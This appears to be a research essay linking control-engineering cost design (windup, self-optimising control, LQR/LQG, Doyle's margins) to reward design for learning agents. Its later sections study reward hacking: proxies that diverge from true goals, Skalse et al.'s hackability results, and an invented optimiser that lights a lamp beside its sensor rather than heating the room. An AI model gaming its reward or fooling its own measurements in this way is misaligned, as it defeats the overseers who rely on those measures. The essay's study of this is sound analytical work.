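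Reward designers can build an integrator without noticing, for example when a training program increases the penalty for breaking a limit for as long as the agent breaks it. If the agent has no action that would satisfy the limit, the penalty keeps growing, and once compliance becomes possible, the penalty may outweigh almost everything else in the reward. Much as with an integrator in a controller, the remedy is to stop increasing the penalty when it cannot affect the agent's behaviour.

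### Choosing what to hold constant

Anti-windup corrects a controller whose controlled variable is already chosen. *Plantwide control* (Skogestad, 2000) addresses the earlier decision of which variable to control. Skogestad argued that control theory offered many algorithms for reaching a setpoint but little help with this choice.

Plants divide control into layers. An optimiser, which may be a human engineer, recomputes setpoints perhaps once an hour or once a day, and simple feedback loops keep the controlled variables at those setpoints in between. In principle, a central optimiser could do without fixed setpoints by estimating every disturbance and continually recomputing the most profitable action. Skogestad thought this unlikely in practice, largely because the controller would have no predetermined links between measurements and actions, so it would depend entirely on an accurate dynamic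 model of the whole plant.

In the meantime conditions change, and the setpoints are no longer quite the best ones. Skogestad measures the cost of this as a loss:

L = J(u,d) − Jopt(d)

Here u is the action, such as a valve position, and d is an uncontrolled disturbance, such as a change in the raw material. J(u,d) is the cost of running the plant with that action and disturbance, and Jopt(d) is the lowest cost achievable under the same disturbance. Control is "self-optimising" if constant setpoints keep the loss acceptably small.

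When someone bakes a cake, the best heat input depends on the oven, the room and how often the door is opened, but the best oven temperature is nearly the same everywhere, so a cookbook can print it. Skogestad (2004), in *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control*, also considers a marathon runner who wants to finish as fast as possible. Keeping a constant speed is a poor rule on a hilly course and may be impossible on a steep climb. Keeping a constant heart rate makes the runner slow down uphill, as the best plan would.

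Holding a variable constant goes wrong for two reasons. A disturbance may change the variable's best value while the setpoint stays the same, or the variable may not be at its setpoint, usually because of measurement error. A good controlled variable therefore has a best value that hardly changes with disturbances, is easy to measure accurately, and responds strongly to the control action. If there are several controlled variables, they should not all move together.

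Holding the quantity you want to maximize at a fixed setpoint can fail badly. In one of Skogestad's examples, a reactor turns substance A into a product, B, which then turns into an unwanted substance, C. The aim is the highest possible concentration of B, which is 20% under normal conditions, so an engineer might measure B and hold it at 20%. If the share of A in the feed drops from 80% to 60%, the reactor can reach only 15%, and a controller with integral action would keep adjusting its output until the actuator hit a limit. If the feed becomes pure A, the reactor could reach 25%, but the controller would still hold it at 20%.

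Ignoring the product and keeping the amount of liquid in the reactor proportional to the feed rate works better. Over six disturbances and errors, this loses an average of 0.1 percentage points of B, within the 0.5 that Skogestad had set as acceptable. But when the feed contains some B instead of C, the same rule loses 0.81 points, and holding the concentration of A constant becomes the best choice. Skogestad could not easily explain the reversal in physical terms and advised engineers to calculate the loss rather than trust their intuition.

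### A perfect variable with a poor sensor

A smaller example makes it possible to follow the whole calculation. The cost is

J = (u − d)²

so the best action is always to match the disturbance, u = d, and the lowest possible cost is zero. Normally d is zero, but it can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The controller does not observe d directly. It can hold one of several measured signals at zero, and each measurement has an error n, also between −1 and 1.

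The signal 0.1(u − d) looks ideal. It is zero exactly when the action is right, whatever the disturbance. With a measurement error, though, the controller holds 0.1(u − d) + n at zero, so

u − d = −10n

and the loss is 100n², which can be as high as 100. The signal changes by only 0.1 when the action is wrong by a whole unit, so a measurement error of 1 can hide a mistake of 10.

Holding 20u at zero gives u = −n/20, which does not depend on the disturbance. The action misses the disturbance by at most 1.05, for a loss of up to 1.10. Holding 10u − 5d at zero gives u = 0.5d − 0.1n, so the action matches half the disturbance and misses by at most 0.6, for a loss of up to 0.36. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala, in *Self-Optimizing Control*, also consider holding u itself at zero with the same measurement error. Then u = −n, and the loss can reach 4.

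| Signal held at zero | Worst loss, no measurement error | Worst loss, no disturbance | Worst loss, both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1(u − d) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20u | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.10 |
| 10u − 5d | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The best signal overall, 10u − 5d, ranks second in each of the middle columns. An engineer who considered only disturbances would choose the signal with a loss of 100, and one who considered only measurement error would choose 20u.

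The ranking also holds for average losses. If d and n are independent and equally likely to take any value in their ranges, the average losses are about 33, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.67, in the same order as the table. In *Optimal Selection of Controlled Variables*, Halvorsen, Skogestad and colleagues use a different bound, d² + n² ≤ 1, because the largest disturbance and the largest error are unlikely to coincide. With that bound, the worst-case losses are 100, 1.0025 and 0.26 for the first three signals, and Jäschke and colleagues get 2 for the fourth.

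A better sensor would reverse the result. The ideal signal does better than 10u − 5d once its error stays below 0.06 instead of 1, since 100 × 0.06² is 0.36.

Another solution is to combine measurements. Subtracting four times 10u − 5d from 20u gives −20(u − d), which is the ideal quantity again, but 200 times as sensitive to a wrong action. Even if both measurement errors are at their worst, the loss is only 0.0625. Halvorsen and colleagues searched by computer for the best combination of all four signals and, under their own bound, found a worst loss of about 0.04, roughly a sixth of the best single signal's. Controlling the ideal quantity therefore worked when the controller computed it from signals that responded strongly enough.

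### What this means for a reward

The same calculation applies to a learning agent if its sensor has a fixed error. Suppose the agent can observe d, and its reward is minus the square of the reading 0.1(u − d) + n, where n is constant. The reward is highest when the reading is zero, so the agent learns to miss by 10n, as the controller did. If n is instead new random noise at every step, with mean zero and unrelated to the action, it averages out over many trials. Learning takes longer, but the best action is still u = d. A reward designer should therefore worry more about a sensor that is consistently wrong than about one that fluctuates.

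Rewards often respond only weakly to what matters. Suppose the designer of a tutoring program wants pupils to understand mathematics, and rewards the program when parents say, a year later, that their child is good at it. This is close to the true objective, but large differences in understanding may barely change the parents' answers, while a parent's general opinion of the school may change them a lot. A weekly test that covers half the syllabus is a cruder measure, but it responds strongly to what pupils have learned. The test may be the better reward, and a combination of the two may be better still. To choose, the designer can estimate how far each measure, including its error, would move the program away from the designer's objective.

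Like Skogestad's method, such an estimate covers only the disturbances that someone thought to include. He warns that the loss generally doesn't show when a plant is nearing the point where a setpoint becomes impossible to reach. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level was a sensible variable for ordinary operation, but the accident began with a small leak, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had focused mostly on large breaks in the cooling system. Skogestad's method also requires a cost function J that states what the owner wants, at least well enough to compare the candidates. For a plant, J can often be measured in money. A designer who could write an equivalent function for a tutoring program would already have solved much of the problem.

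Measurement error limits the comparison further. Halvorsen and colleagues assume that d and n are independent, which is reasonable for a thermometer that reads two degrees high whatever the valve does. Nothing in the plant searches for actions that make the thermometer misread, but a learning agent's search may find actions that cause errors in its own measure. A rough measure that is accurate for ordinary behaviour, such as the weekly test, can then lose its advantage. If the tutoring program learns to raise marks by drilling pupils on last year's questions, the test will no longer measure what they understand.

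## Did the cost function in optimal control ever state what the engineer wanted?

Optimal control, like Skogestad's method, starts from a cost function. Engineers have mostly picked a cost function they can solve, looked at how the resulting controller behaves, and changed the cost until they liked the behaviour, rather than writing down their goal and solving once for the best controller.

### Choosing weights by trial and error

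The standard method is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. It applies to linear systems, in which the rates of change are weighted sums of the state variables (such as position and speed) and the control inputs. The engineer minimises

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

where x is the list of state variables, measured as deviations from their desired values, and u is the list of control inputs. The matrix Q sets how much each deviation counts, and R sets how much each input costs. A computer then solves a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, and returns the gains by which the controller multiplies the state. Doubling both Q and R changes nothing, so only their relative size matters.

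In the textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, Friedland admits that minimising a quadratic cost integral is rarely the true design objective. Designers often can't express the true objective mathematically, and when they can, the optimal controller is usually almost impossible to compute. Friedland calls the quadratic cost a "practical compromise" and tells designers not to feel guilty about using it.

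It is also impractical to predict what a given pair of weights will do. Friedland recommends computing the gains for a dozen or more combinations of Q and R, simulating each one, and keeping the gains whose response comes closest to the design objectives. This takes a few hours. The engineer may discover in the process that the cost function is missing a penalty. For example, if only the position error carries a weight, the machine may move faster than the engineer wants, and the engineer then adds a penalty on velocity.

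Engineers still design a cost by trying one, solving, checking the result and starting again. Rai, Mou and Anderson (2025) describe this cycle in *Performance Index Shaping for Closed-loop Optimal Control* and note that engineers often regard cost design as an "art form". They distinguish the design objective, which is what the engineer wants, from the performance index, which is the formula the computer minimises. An objective such as a quick response with little overshoot can be measured on a few simulated runs, but the index has to cover every possible starting state and meet mathematical conditions that guarantee a solution.

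A water tank shows the routine on a small scale. Let x be the deviation of the water level from its setpoint in centimetres, and u the net inflow in centimetres per minute, so that dx/dt = u. The cost is the integral of qx² + ru². With the controller u = −kx, a starting deviation x₀ decays exponentially, and the total cost is

x₀² (q + rk²) / 2k

which is lowest at k = √(q/r).

With q = 1 and r = 1, the gain is 1 and a deviation shrinks by 63% in a minute. Suppose the engineer finds this too slow and tries q = 4 and q = 9, which give gains of 2 and 3. For a 10 cm deviation, those gains require flows of 20 and 30 cm a minute. If the pump can manage only 25, the engineer settles on q = 4. The pump's limit determined that choice, so it would be a mistake to read the 4 as a considered view of how bad a deviation is.

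If there is only one gain, k, the engineer might as well choose it directly. A cost function is more useful in larger systems. A system with ten state variables and four inputs has 40 gains to set, but the engineer can start with 14 weights, one for each state variable and each input. Under mild conditions, any positive weights also give a stable loop, at least in the model.

### Almost any controller is optimal for some cost

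The tank formula can also be used in reverse, to find a cost function for a given gain. Any positive gain k is optimal if q = k² and r = 1, so an engineer who sets the gain by feel has a controller that is optimal for some cost function, even though they never minimised one.

Systems that are unstable without control leave less freedom. Consider a reactor that heats up faster the hotter it gets, with dx/dt = x + u, where x is the temperature deviation and a negative u means cooling. The controller u = −kx stabilises it only if k is greater than 1. The total cost is then

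x₀² (q + rk²) / 2(k − 1)

and the best gain is k = 1 + √(1 + q/r). Since q cannot be negative, no optimal gain is below 2. A gain of 1.5 stabilises the reactor perfectly well, but it would minimise this cost only with q = −0.75r, which would mean rewarding temperature deviations.

Kalman found the general rule in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). It uses the return difference, a measure of what feedback does to the effects of variations in a system's components. Where its size is above 1, feedback reduces those effects, and where it is below 1, feedback amplifies them. A stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the return difference is at least 1 in size at every frequency. For the reactor, the square of its size at frequency ω is

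(ω² + (k − 1)²) / (ω² + 1)

which is at least 1 at all frequencies only when k is 2 or more. With a gain of 1.5, the return difference drops to 0.5 for slow variations. For the tank, the corresponding expression is (ω² + k²)/ω², which is always above 1.

This gives optimal controllers some tolerance for error. If the reactor's actuator delivers only 60% of what the controller commands, a gain of 2 acts like 1.2 and the loop stays stable, while a gain of 1.5 acts like 0.9 and the temperature runs away. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, any LQR loop tolerates an unlimited increase in its gain, a reduction to half, or 60 degrees of phase lag, a measure of how much delay the loop can absorb. These margins apply when the cost contains no cross term, which is a product of state and control.

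Adding a cross term removes the restriction on which gains can be optimal. Suppose the engineer cares about how fast the reactor's temperature changes and doesn't mind how much cooling this takes. The cost could be the integral of (dx/dt)² + 0.25x². Because dx/dt = x + u, this expands to

1.25x² + 2xu + u²

and the optimal gain is exactly 1.5. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear controller which multiplies the state by fixed gains is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term. If the cost may also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to linear controllers with internal memory, such as an integral term.

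The result is so general because a cost function can simply restate a controller's rule. The cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise, so a gain of 1.5 is optimal for it. A gain of 0.5 is likewise optimal for (u + 0.5x)², even though the reactor then overheats without limit while the cost stays at zero. The fact that a controller is optimal is therefore no reason to use it until someone has justified the cost function.

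If a cost function has no cross terms, its form can rule out behaviour an engineer would want. For a mass moved by a force (d²y/dt² = u), Brockett notes in *Optimal Linear Systems with Polynomial Performance Measures* that the optimal controllers for quadratic costs have a damping ratio above 0.707. That limits overshoot to about 4%, so if an engineer would accept 10% for a quicker response, no choice of weights will produce that response. With higher even powers in the cost, the lower limit on damping falls towards 0.5, which allows an overshoot of about 16%.

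Some engineers now start with a controller whose behaviour they prefer and derive a cost function from it. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) analyses how to construct a cost that reproduces a linear controller chosen beforehand. The method also covers model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. *On cost design in applications of optimal control* (2021) starts with a controller that stabilises the system and builds a cost function for which that controller is optimal.

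### What the quadratic cost left out

Optimal control had critics early on. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) considered the proposal to use it to hold industrial plants near a steady state. They concluded that quadratic optimal control was usually not feasible there and could have serious defects where it was feasible.

In the older style of design, the engineer specified qualities such as stability and a suitable speed of response, and any controller that met the specification would do. Engineers still need judgement when they design a controller to minimise a single cost, although this approach seemed to leave no room for it. According to the textbook chapter *Optimal control for state-space models*, a theoretically optimal controller may be quite unsatisfactory because the model is inadequate or the cost omits something that matters. But including everything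 that matters could make the problem too complicated to solve, so the engineer has to judge which compromise to make.

A quadratic cost has no term for how the loop should behave if the model is slightly wrong. LQR controllers still handle this fairly well, as the reactor example showed. But LQR assumes that the controller can measure every state variable. When it can't, engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing variables from noisy measurements. The combination, called the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, is also optimal, in the sense that it has the lowest average cost when the model and the assumed noise are right.

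Many engineers hoped that LQG controllers would have guaranteed margins like those of LQR. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question in a paper whose whole abstract is "There are none." His counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables, only one of which the controller measures. Let q be the weight on the state and σ the intensity of the disturbances, with a weight of 1 on control and a measurement noise of 1. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by more than the fraction

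1 / [(2 + √(4 + q)) (2 + √(4 + σ))]

When q and σ both equal 1, an actuator 5.6% too strong makes the control loop unstable. When both equal 60, an actuator 1% too strong does the same. No choice of q and σ raises the tolerance above 6.25%.

An engineer who sees a sluggish simulation might well raise q to hold the state more tightly. Doyle remarked that engineers had often treated such changes as ways to make a design less sensitive, but here the changes made it more fragile. A simulation with the nominal model would not show this, because the nominal loop is stable at every setting.

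The counterexample doesn't prove that LQG controllers are usually fragile, and Bernhardsson and Åström give several reasons for their popularity. The method is automatic, handles multiple inputs and outputs, and suits spacecraft and aircraft, for which good models often exist. It also shows the best performance achievable under the stated cost, which is useful even if nobody builds the controller. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design, as classical designers did. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which gives up some optimality to make the loop more robust.

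### When the best reward differs from the goal

Reinforcement learning has its own theory of why a designer might train an agent on something other than the true objective. Suppose the designer measures success by a function G of the agent's whole history. The optimal reward problem is to find

R* = the reward R that maximises the average of G when the agent learns from R

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto) puts the idea in evolutionary terms, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) develops it further. In their setting, G is evolutionary success. An animal cannot work out how a meal will affect its number of descendants, so it does better if it finds food rewarding.

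If an agent could always find the best possible behaviour, no reward would work better than G itself, so a substitute can help only if the agent has some limitation. Suppose the heating agent from the first section, which is penalised for cold from 6 a.m., plans only one hour ahead, but the room takes two hours to warm up. The agent starts heating at 5 and the room is warm at 7. If the designer moves the start of the penalty to 5 a.m., the agent starts at 4 and the room is warm at 6, as the designer wanted.

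Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, tested alternative cost functions for the planner of a simulated self-driving car. The planner looked 5 steps ahead in tasks lasting 15 or 20 steps. The true cost covered collisions, leaving the road, driving on lane lines and straying from a target speed. In each scenario, a search program ran the planner with 85 alternative sets of weights and scored every drive by the true cost. In all three scenarios, the car did better by the true cost when the planner minimised a different one.

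| Situation | Limitation of the planner | How the substitute cost differed | Reduction in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead in the same lane | Looks too few steps ahead to see the benefit of changing lanes | Added a penalty for staying in the centre of the lane | 86% |
| Another car blocks the way to the right-hand lane | Finds only plans close to its starting guess | Reduced the collision penalty and raised the penalty for being far from the right-hand lane | 24% |
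| Slow car ahead about to choose a lane | Ignores the fact that it can replan once it knows more | Reduced the penalty for driving on lane lines and raised the one for going too slowly | 49% |

In the last scenario, the car braked and picked a lane arbitrarily when the planner used the true cost. With the substitute cost, it kept its speed and waited until one lane became free before choosing. The search also found good substitutes when the researchers added a crosswind that the planner's model didn't include.

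A more common remedy for a short horizon is to keep the true cost and add a terminal cost, an estimate of the cost incurred after the plan ends. In the first scenario, this reduced the true cost by 60%. Using the substitute cost as well brought the reduction to 80%, which Jain and colleagues took as evidence that the two methods complement each other. But the substitute cost alone had achieved 86%, so the combination improved only on the terminal cost.

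The choice of cost also affects how hard it is to find a working controller at all. Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, studied costs of the form

‖y‖² + ε‖u‖²

where y is the set of quantities that the designer chooses to penalise. Making ε smaller demands that the controller drive y to zero more aggressively. If the rest of the system settles down by itself once y is zero, a smaller ε allows the planner to look less far ahead. If the rest of the system is unstable, the planner eventually has to look further and further ahead as ε shrinks. A cart balancing a pole is an example of the unstable kind when y is only the cart's position, because the pole falls over while the cart stands still. Simulations with reinforcement learning showed the same divide. Two cost functions may therefore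 express much the same wish, while one is far harder for the algorithm to work with.

### The case for stating the true goal

Knox and his co-authors take the stricter view that a reward should rank outcomes as people would. The cost that worked best when a car blocked the right-hand lane would probably not meet that standard. It gives collisions less weight than the true cost does, and it was useful only because the planner would not otherwise have found a route that avoided one.

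The main argument for this view is that a substitute reward depends on the agent's limitations. If the designer of the heating system replaces the agent with one that plans two hours ahead and leaves the penalty at 5 a.m., the new agent starts heating at 3 and wastes an hour's fuel every morning. With the penalty at 6, it would have started at 4, the right time. Improving an agent may therefore do harm if its reward is a substitute, though it should generally help if the reward states the true goal.

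A cost function that states what the engineer wants is also easier for others to check. A passenger can have an opinion on how many late arrivals are as bad as one crash, but judging whether a penalty for driving in the centre of a lane is reasonable requires knowing which planner will use it.

In practice, a designer can have both. Jain and colleagues could search for a substitute cost only because they had already written down the true one, which they used to judge every candidate. Rai and colleagues also cite research showing that some changes to a reward speed up learning without altering the optimal policy. In the best-known method, the agent gains a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses it on moving back, with an adjustment for discounting. Under that rule, Knox's agent on the grid could not profit from stepping back and forth.

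If a designer adjusts a reward until the agent's behaviour looks right but never writes down what "right" means, the reward is only a substitute for what they want. They can then judge the agent only by their impression of the runs they happened to watch. The reward can't serve as an independent check, because they fitted it to those same runs.

### When watching the behaviour is enough

LQR designers are often in that position, and their method still works well. One reason is that an engineer can learn a lot from a few simulations of a linear system. If the reactor's starting deviation doubles, every later deviation doubles too, so the engineer can work out the response to a large disturbance from the response to a small one. Small changes in the weights also have small effects. Raising q/r from 3 to 3.3 moves the reactor's gain from 3 to 3.07, so the engineer can approach a good design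 in steps. The finished controller is a short list of gains, which the engineer can analyse directly to check properties such as the margins Doyle worried about.

Even in control engineering, this stops working when the system leaves its linear range. Suppose the reactor's cooling cannot exceed 1, and the gain is 3. The temperature returns to its setpoint from a deviation of 0.9, but from 1.1 even full cooling cannot keep up with the self-heating, and the temperature climbs without limit. An engineer who had tested only smaller deviations would have had no warning. Friedland notes that a loop can be stable according to the linear analysis but unstable once an actuator reaches its limit. He advises making R large enough to avoid this in normal operation, which requires the engineer to know what normal operation includes.

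A small change in the reward can abruptly change a learning agent's behaviour. In Knox's driving example, where one trip in ten ends in a crash, the better choice switches from driving to parking at a crash score of −90. An agent trained with a score of −80 or −89 therefore drives, and one trained with −91 stays parked. A designer who compared only the first two agents would see identical behaviour and might conclude that the crash penalty hardly mattered. Behaviour may also change abruptly when the reward stays the same but the agent becomes more capable.

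Unlike with a linear controller, the designer also cannot infer what a neural network will do in new situations from its behaviour in a few familiar ones. Jain and colleagues tested their substitute costs from 24 starting positions and speeds that the search had not used. For the first two scenarios, tuning on a single start was enough. In the third, where the other car had yet to choose a lane, costs tuned on fewer than five starts often did worse than the true cost, and they did consistently better only when tuned on more than five. This was a simulation with two cars and a known true cost, in which only the car's initial position and speed varied. A designer who tunes by eye for open roads has to cover far more conditions, without a true cost to use in checking which ones the tuning has missed.

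## Did simple controllers stay safe because they could do so little?

An engineer can learn a lot about a linear controller from a few simulations, partly because its structure limits what it can do. The same restriction might explain why engineers could give machines imperfect objectives for decades without causing more disasters. Norbert Wiener suggested something close to this in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he wrote that "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". He thought an inadequate view of human purpose had done little damage in the past only because technical limits came with it.

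The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument about AI. In a New York Times article, he grouped autopilots that minimise deviations from level flight with AI systems, because in both cases people fix an objective and the machine pursues it (Russell, 2019). In *If We Succeed*, he wrote that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely (Russell, 2022). A book review by AI and Faith quotes him explaining that this way of building machines used to work because the machines "were stupid and had a limited scope of action". People who had put in the wrong objective could probably switch the machine off, correct it and try again.

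Part of the claim is true by definition, since no controller can do worse than the worst behaviour in its policy class. The rest needs historical evidence that the policy classes of classical controllers contained few very harmful behaviours, and that this kept people safe, rather than something else about the plant or its operators. Wiener and Russell argue for the historical part in a sentence or two and give no data. Russell's sentence also mixes two explanations, a limited scope of action and an off switch.

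### A bound on the loss

A short proof shows what a restriction can guarantee. Let T(π) be the true score of a policy π and P(π) its proxy score, and suppose that the two differ by at most e for every policy in the class:

|P(π) − T(π)| ≤ e

Let p be the policy with the highest proxy score in the class and t the policy with the highest true score. Then

T(p) ≥ P(p) − e ≥ P(t) − e ≥ T(t) − 2e

The outer steps use the assumption about e, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy score than p. The true score of the policy chosen by the proxy is therefore at most 2e below that of the best policy in the class. The loss can come very close to 2e. Suppose two policies have true scores of 10.1 and 12, and the proxy is wrong by up to 1. Their proxy scores may then be 11.1 and 11.0, so we would choose the worse policy and lose 1.9.

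Removing policies from the class cannot increase e, because every remaining policy was already in it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proves the matching result for the largest amount by which a proxy overrates any policy in a class. This amount is at least as large for a class as for any smaller class it contains.

These statements are about the worst case, and the actual loss can increase when the class of policies shrinks. Suppose a proxy scores three policies 10, 5 and 4, and their true scores are 10, 3 and 5. Maximizing the proxy selects the first policy, which is also the best. If a restriction removes that policy, maximizing the proxy selects the second, whose true score is 3, although the third has a true score of 5.

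### The room and the lamp

An invented example shows a restriction working. A room is at 10 °C without heating, and a 1 kW heater brings it to 20 °C. Beside the temperature sensor stands a small lamp that draws 0.01 kW. The lamp raises the sensor's reading by 10 degrees but has almost no effect on the room. The proxy cost is

(reading − 20)² + 0.1 × power in kW

The true cost has the same form, with the room's temperature in place of the reading.

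| Action | Reading (°C) | Room (°C) | Proxy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Heater on | 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lamp on | 20 | 10 | 0.001 | 100.001 |

A proportional-integral controller wired only to the heater cannot turn on the lamp. As long as the lamp stays off, the reading equals the room temperature whatever the controller does, so e is zero. When the controller has added enough heat to bring the reading to 20 °C, the room is at 20 °C too.

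An optimiser that can use both devices chooses the lamp, because 0.001 is less than 0.1, and leaves the room at 10 °C. It only has to compare total costs, so it doesn't need to represent the sensor's weakness. If the heater can deliver up to 1 kW and the lamp up to 0.01 kW, the two costs can differ by as much as 100. The bound on the loss is then 200, and the actual loss is 99.9.

In this example, safety depends on which actuators the system can reach, and the simplicity of the controller's formula adds no protection. An optimiser connected only to the heater would run it at 0.9995 kW and bring the room to 19.995 °C, which no occupant could distinguish from the simple controller's result.

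Now suppose the heater blows warm air towards the sensor, so that each kilowatt raises the reading by 20 degrees and the room temperature by 10. The simple controller settles at 0.5 kW, where the sensor reads 20 °C but the room is at 15 °C. Limiting the controller to one device no longer helps, because using that device causes the error.

### Which errors a restriction excludes

Wahi illustrates the same point about a search with a numerical example. A system produces one of five outputs, whose true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Its starting probabilities give an average true value of 0.31. A flexible method can redistribute the probabilities freely but incurs a penalty for moving them away from their starting values. A restricted method can adjust only one number, within fixed limits, which shifts probability towards one end of the list or the other.

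When the proxy overrated the two rarest outputs, the flexible method at first raised the true average to 0.67, but the average fell to 0.40 as the penalty weakened. The restricted method could not concentrate on the worst of the overrated outputs and finished at 0.60. A second proxy overrated the first output, which was worthless and already made up half of what the system produced. With this proxy, the restricted method lowered the true average to 0.04, while its proxy score was 0.87. These are exact calculations on invented probabilities, with no trained model, but they show that restricting the method does not protect against an error close to the system's starting behavior.

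In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe no matter how the search proceeds. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable on a set of policies if the two rewards rank at least two of those policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. The pair is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but is worth less to the owner.

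If the robot's battery lasts for only one room, the proxy becomes safe because the robot can do less. Each room is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy and the owner no longer rank any two policies in opposite order.

Letting the robot choose at random makes the pair hackable again. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and stays idle the other half averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy again ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a set of policies includes every small variation around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the whole set exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy in the set the same value. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of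 randomness, does not avoid the problem.

For finite sets of policies, the same researchers concluded that some less trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. A set of two policies always fails this condition. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy that reverses the ranking is hackable, so an unhackable proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or useless because it ranks the two equally.

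A guarantee may also be of little use if it covers only a few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a proxy unhackable relative to two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. The proxy therefore doesn't rank the worse of the two higher, but the result doesn't cover other policies the agent might adopt during training.

None of this proves that a PID controller is safe. The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and a PID controller's three gains can take infinitely many values. Those values produce only a thin slice of all possible policies, and Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite sets without volume allow an imperfect proxy that can't be hacked, while others don't. Their theory better supports the converse, that a very large policy class nearly always contains policies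 that an imperfect proxy misranks. They conclude that to prevent reward hacking in practice, designers must limit the possible policies, limit the optimisation, or stop optimising rewards altogether. They also point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, since a search may never reach the policies that exploit it.

### Blind obedience and exploitation

The accidents in aircraft and process plants show that simple controllers can do great harm. Wahi's second proxy and the crashes involve different failures, so they are not the same kind of evidence against the restriction claim.

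A machine causes harm through blind obedience when it follows its rule even though the target or the measurement is wrong. Harm comes from exploitation when a search selects a harmful behaviour because that behaviour scores well on a faulty proxy. Both can leave the room cold. If a guest switches on the lamp, the simple controller reads 20 °C and leaves the heater off, so the room stays at 10 °C. The optimiser switches on the lamp itself, and the room again stays at 10 °C.

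The difference appears over time. The guest may never touch the lamp, but the optimiser will use it whenever that is easier than heating the room. If the owner removes the lamp, the simple controller works properly again. The optimiser also heats the room if the heater is its only option, but if it can reach anything else that easily warms the sensor, it will use that instead.

All five crashes described earlier were cases of obedience or of a controller that had stopped controlling speed. The Turkish Airlines autothrottle, for example, had not searched for a false altitude. Restricting a controller's structure does not prevent blind obedience, because a wrong target can make e large even in a very small class. An autopilot that can only fly constant rates of descent can still fly both the 800 feet a minute that the Air Inter pilots needed and the 3,300 they got, and whichever rate is the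 setpoint scores best on the proxy.

Wiener's fables are mostly about obedience. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, the broom carries water because the boy told it to, and keeps going until he nearly drowns. But in his 1960 article Wiener also described a checkers program that searched. It evaluated positions with a fixed list of factors, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and adjusted the weights after studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

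That program had a rigid structure and few adjustable weights, yet its play was varied and surprising because it used those weights to choose moves in a great many positions. The number of adjustable weights is therefore a poor measure of the range of behavior a policy class allows.

Russell's example of harm from a wrong objective also involves a narrow range of actions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he writes that social-media algorithms learned to increase clicks by manipulating people's preferences. These algorithms, which Russell described as relatively simple, do little more than choose what to show next. If he is right about the damage, a system that can take only a few kinds of action can exploit a faulty objective on a large scale when it acts billions of times on people who change in response.

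### Other explanations for the safety record

Most controllers with a wrong target never caused an accident, but their structure is only one possible reason. One way to test that explanation is to keep the controller the same and change something else. The aircraft in the third row of the table is real. The other cases are the invented ones used earlier, except that the furnace now has an interlock.

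| Controller, unchanged | What differs | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| PID loop with its sensor stuck at a low reading, in freezing weather | A 5 kW or a 10 kW furnace | The room heads for 25 °C or for 50 °C |
| The same loop with the 10 kW furnace | An interlock at 30 °C, or none | The heat goes off at 30 °C, or the room heads for 50 °C |
| MCAS with a faulty vane on the Lion Air aircraft | The crews on two successive flights | A safe landing, or a crash that killed 189 people |
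| Reactor controller with a gain of 3 and limited cooling | A starting deviation of 0.9 or 1.1 | The temperature returns to its setpoint, or climbs without limit |

In every row, the controller uses the same formula in both cases, so the formula cannot be the reason one outcome is mild and the other severe.

The first row is about authority. The furnace's size sets the 25 °C ceiling, so an optimiser connected to that furnace would face the same ceiling. Russell's phrase "limited scope of action" covers both authority and structure, but a reward designer needs to separate them, because limiting what a learning agent's actuators can do doesn't require giving the agent a simple formula.

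Interlocks protect against hazards that someone has foreseen. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener accepted that failsafe devices were legitimate and useful against an understood danger. A pump, for example, can be designed to empty itself instead of exploding when it fails. But he thought such devices had very little value against a danger nobody had recognised. Interlocks may therefore explain much of the safety record for known hazards such as overheating, but less of it for wrong targets that nobody foresaw.

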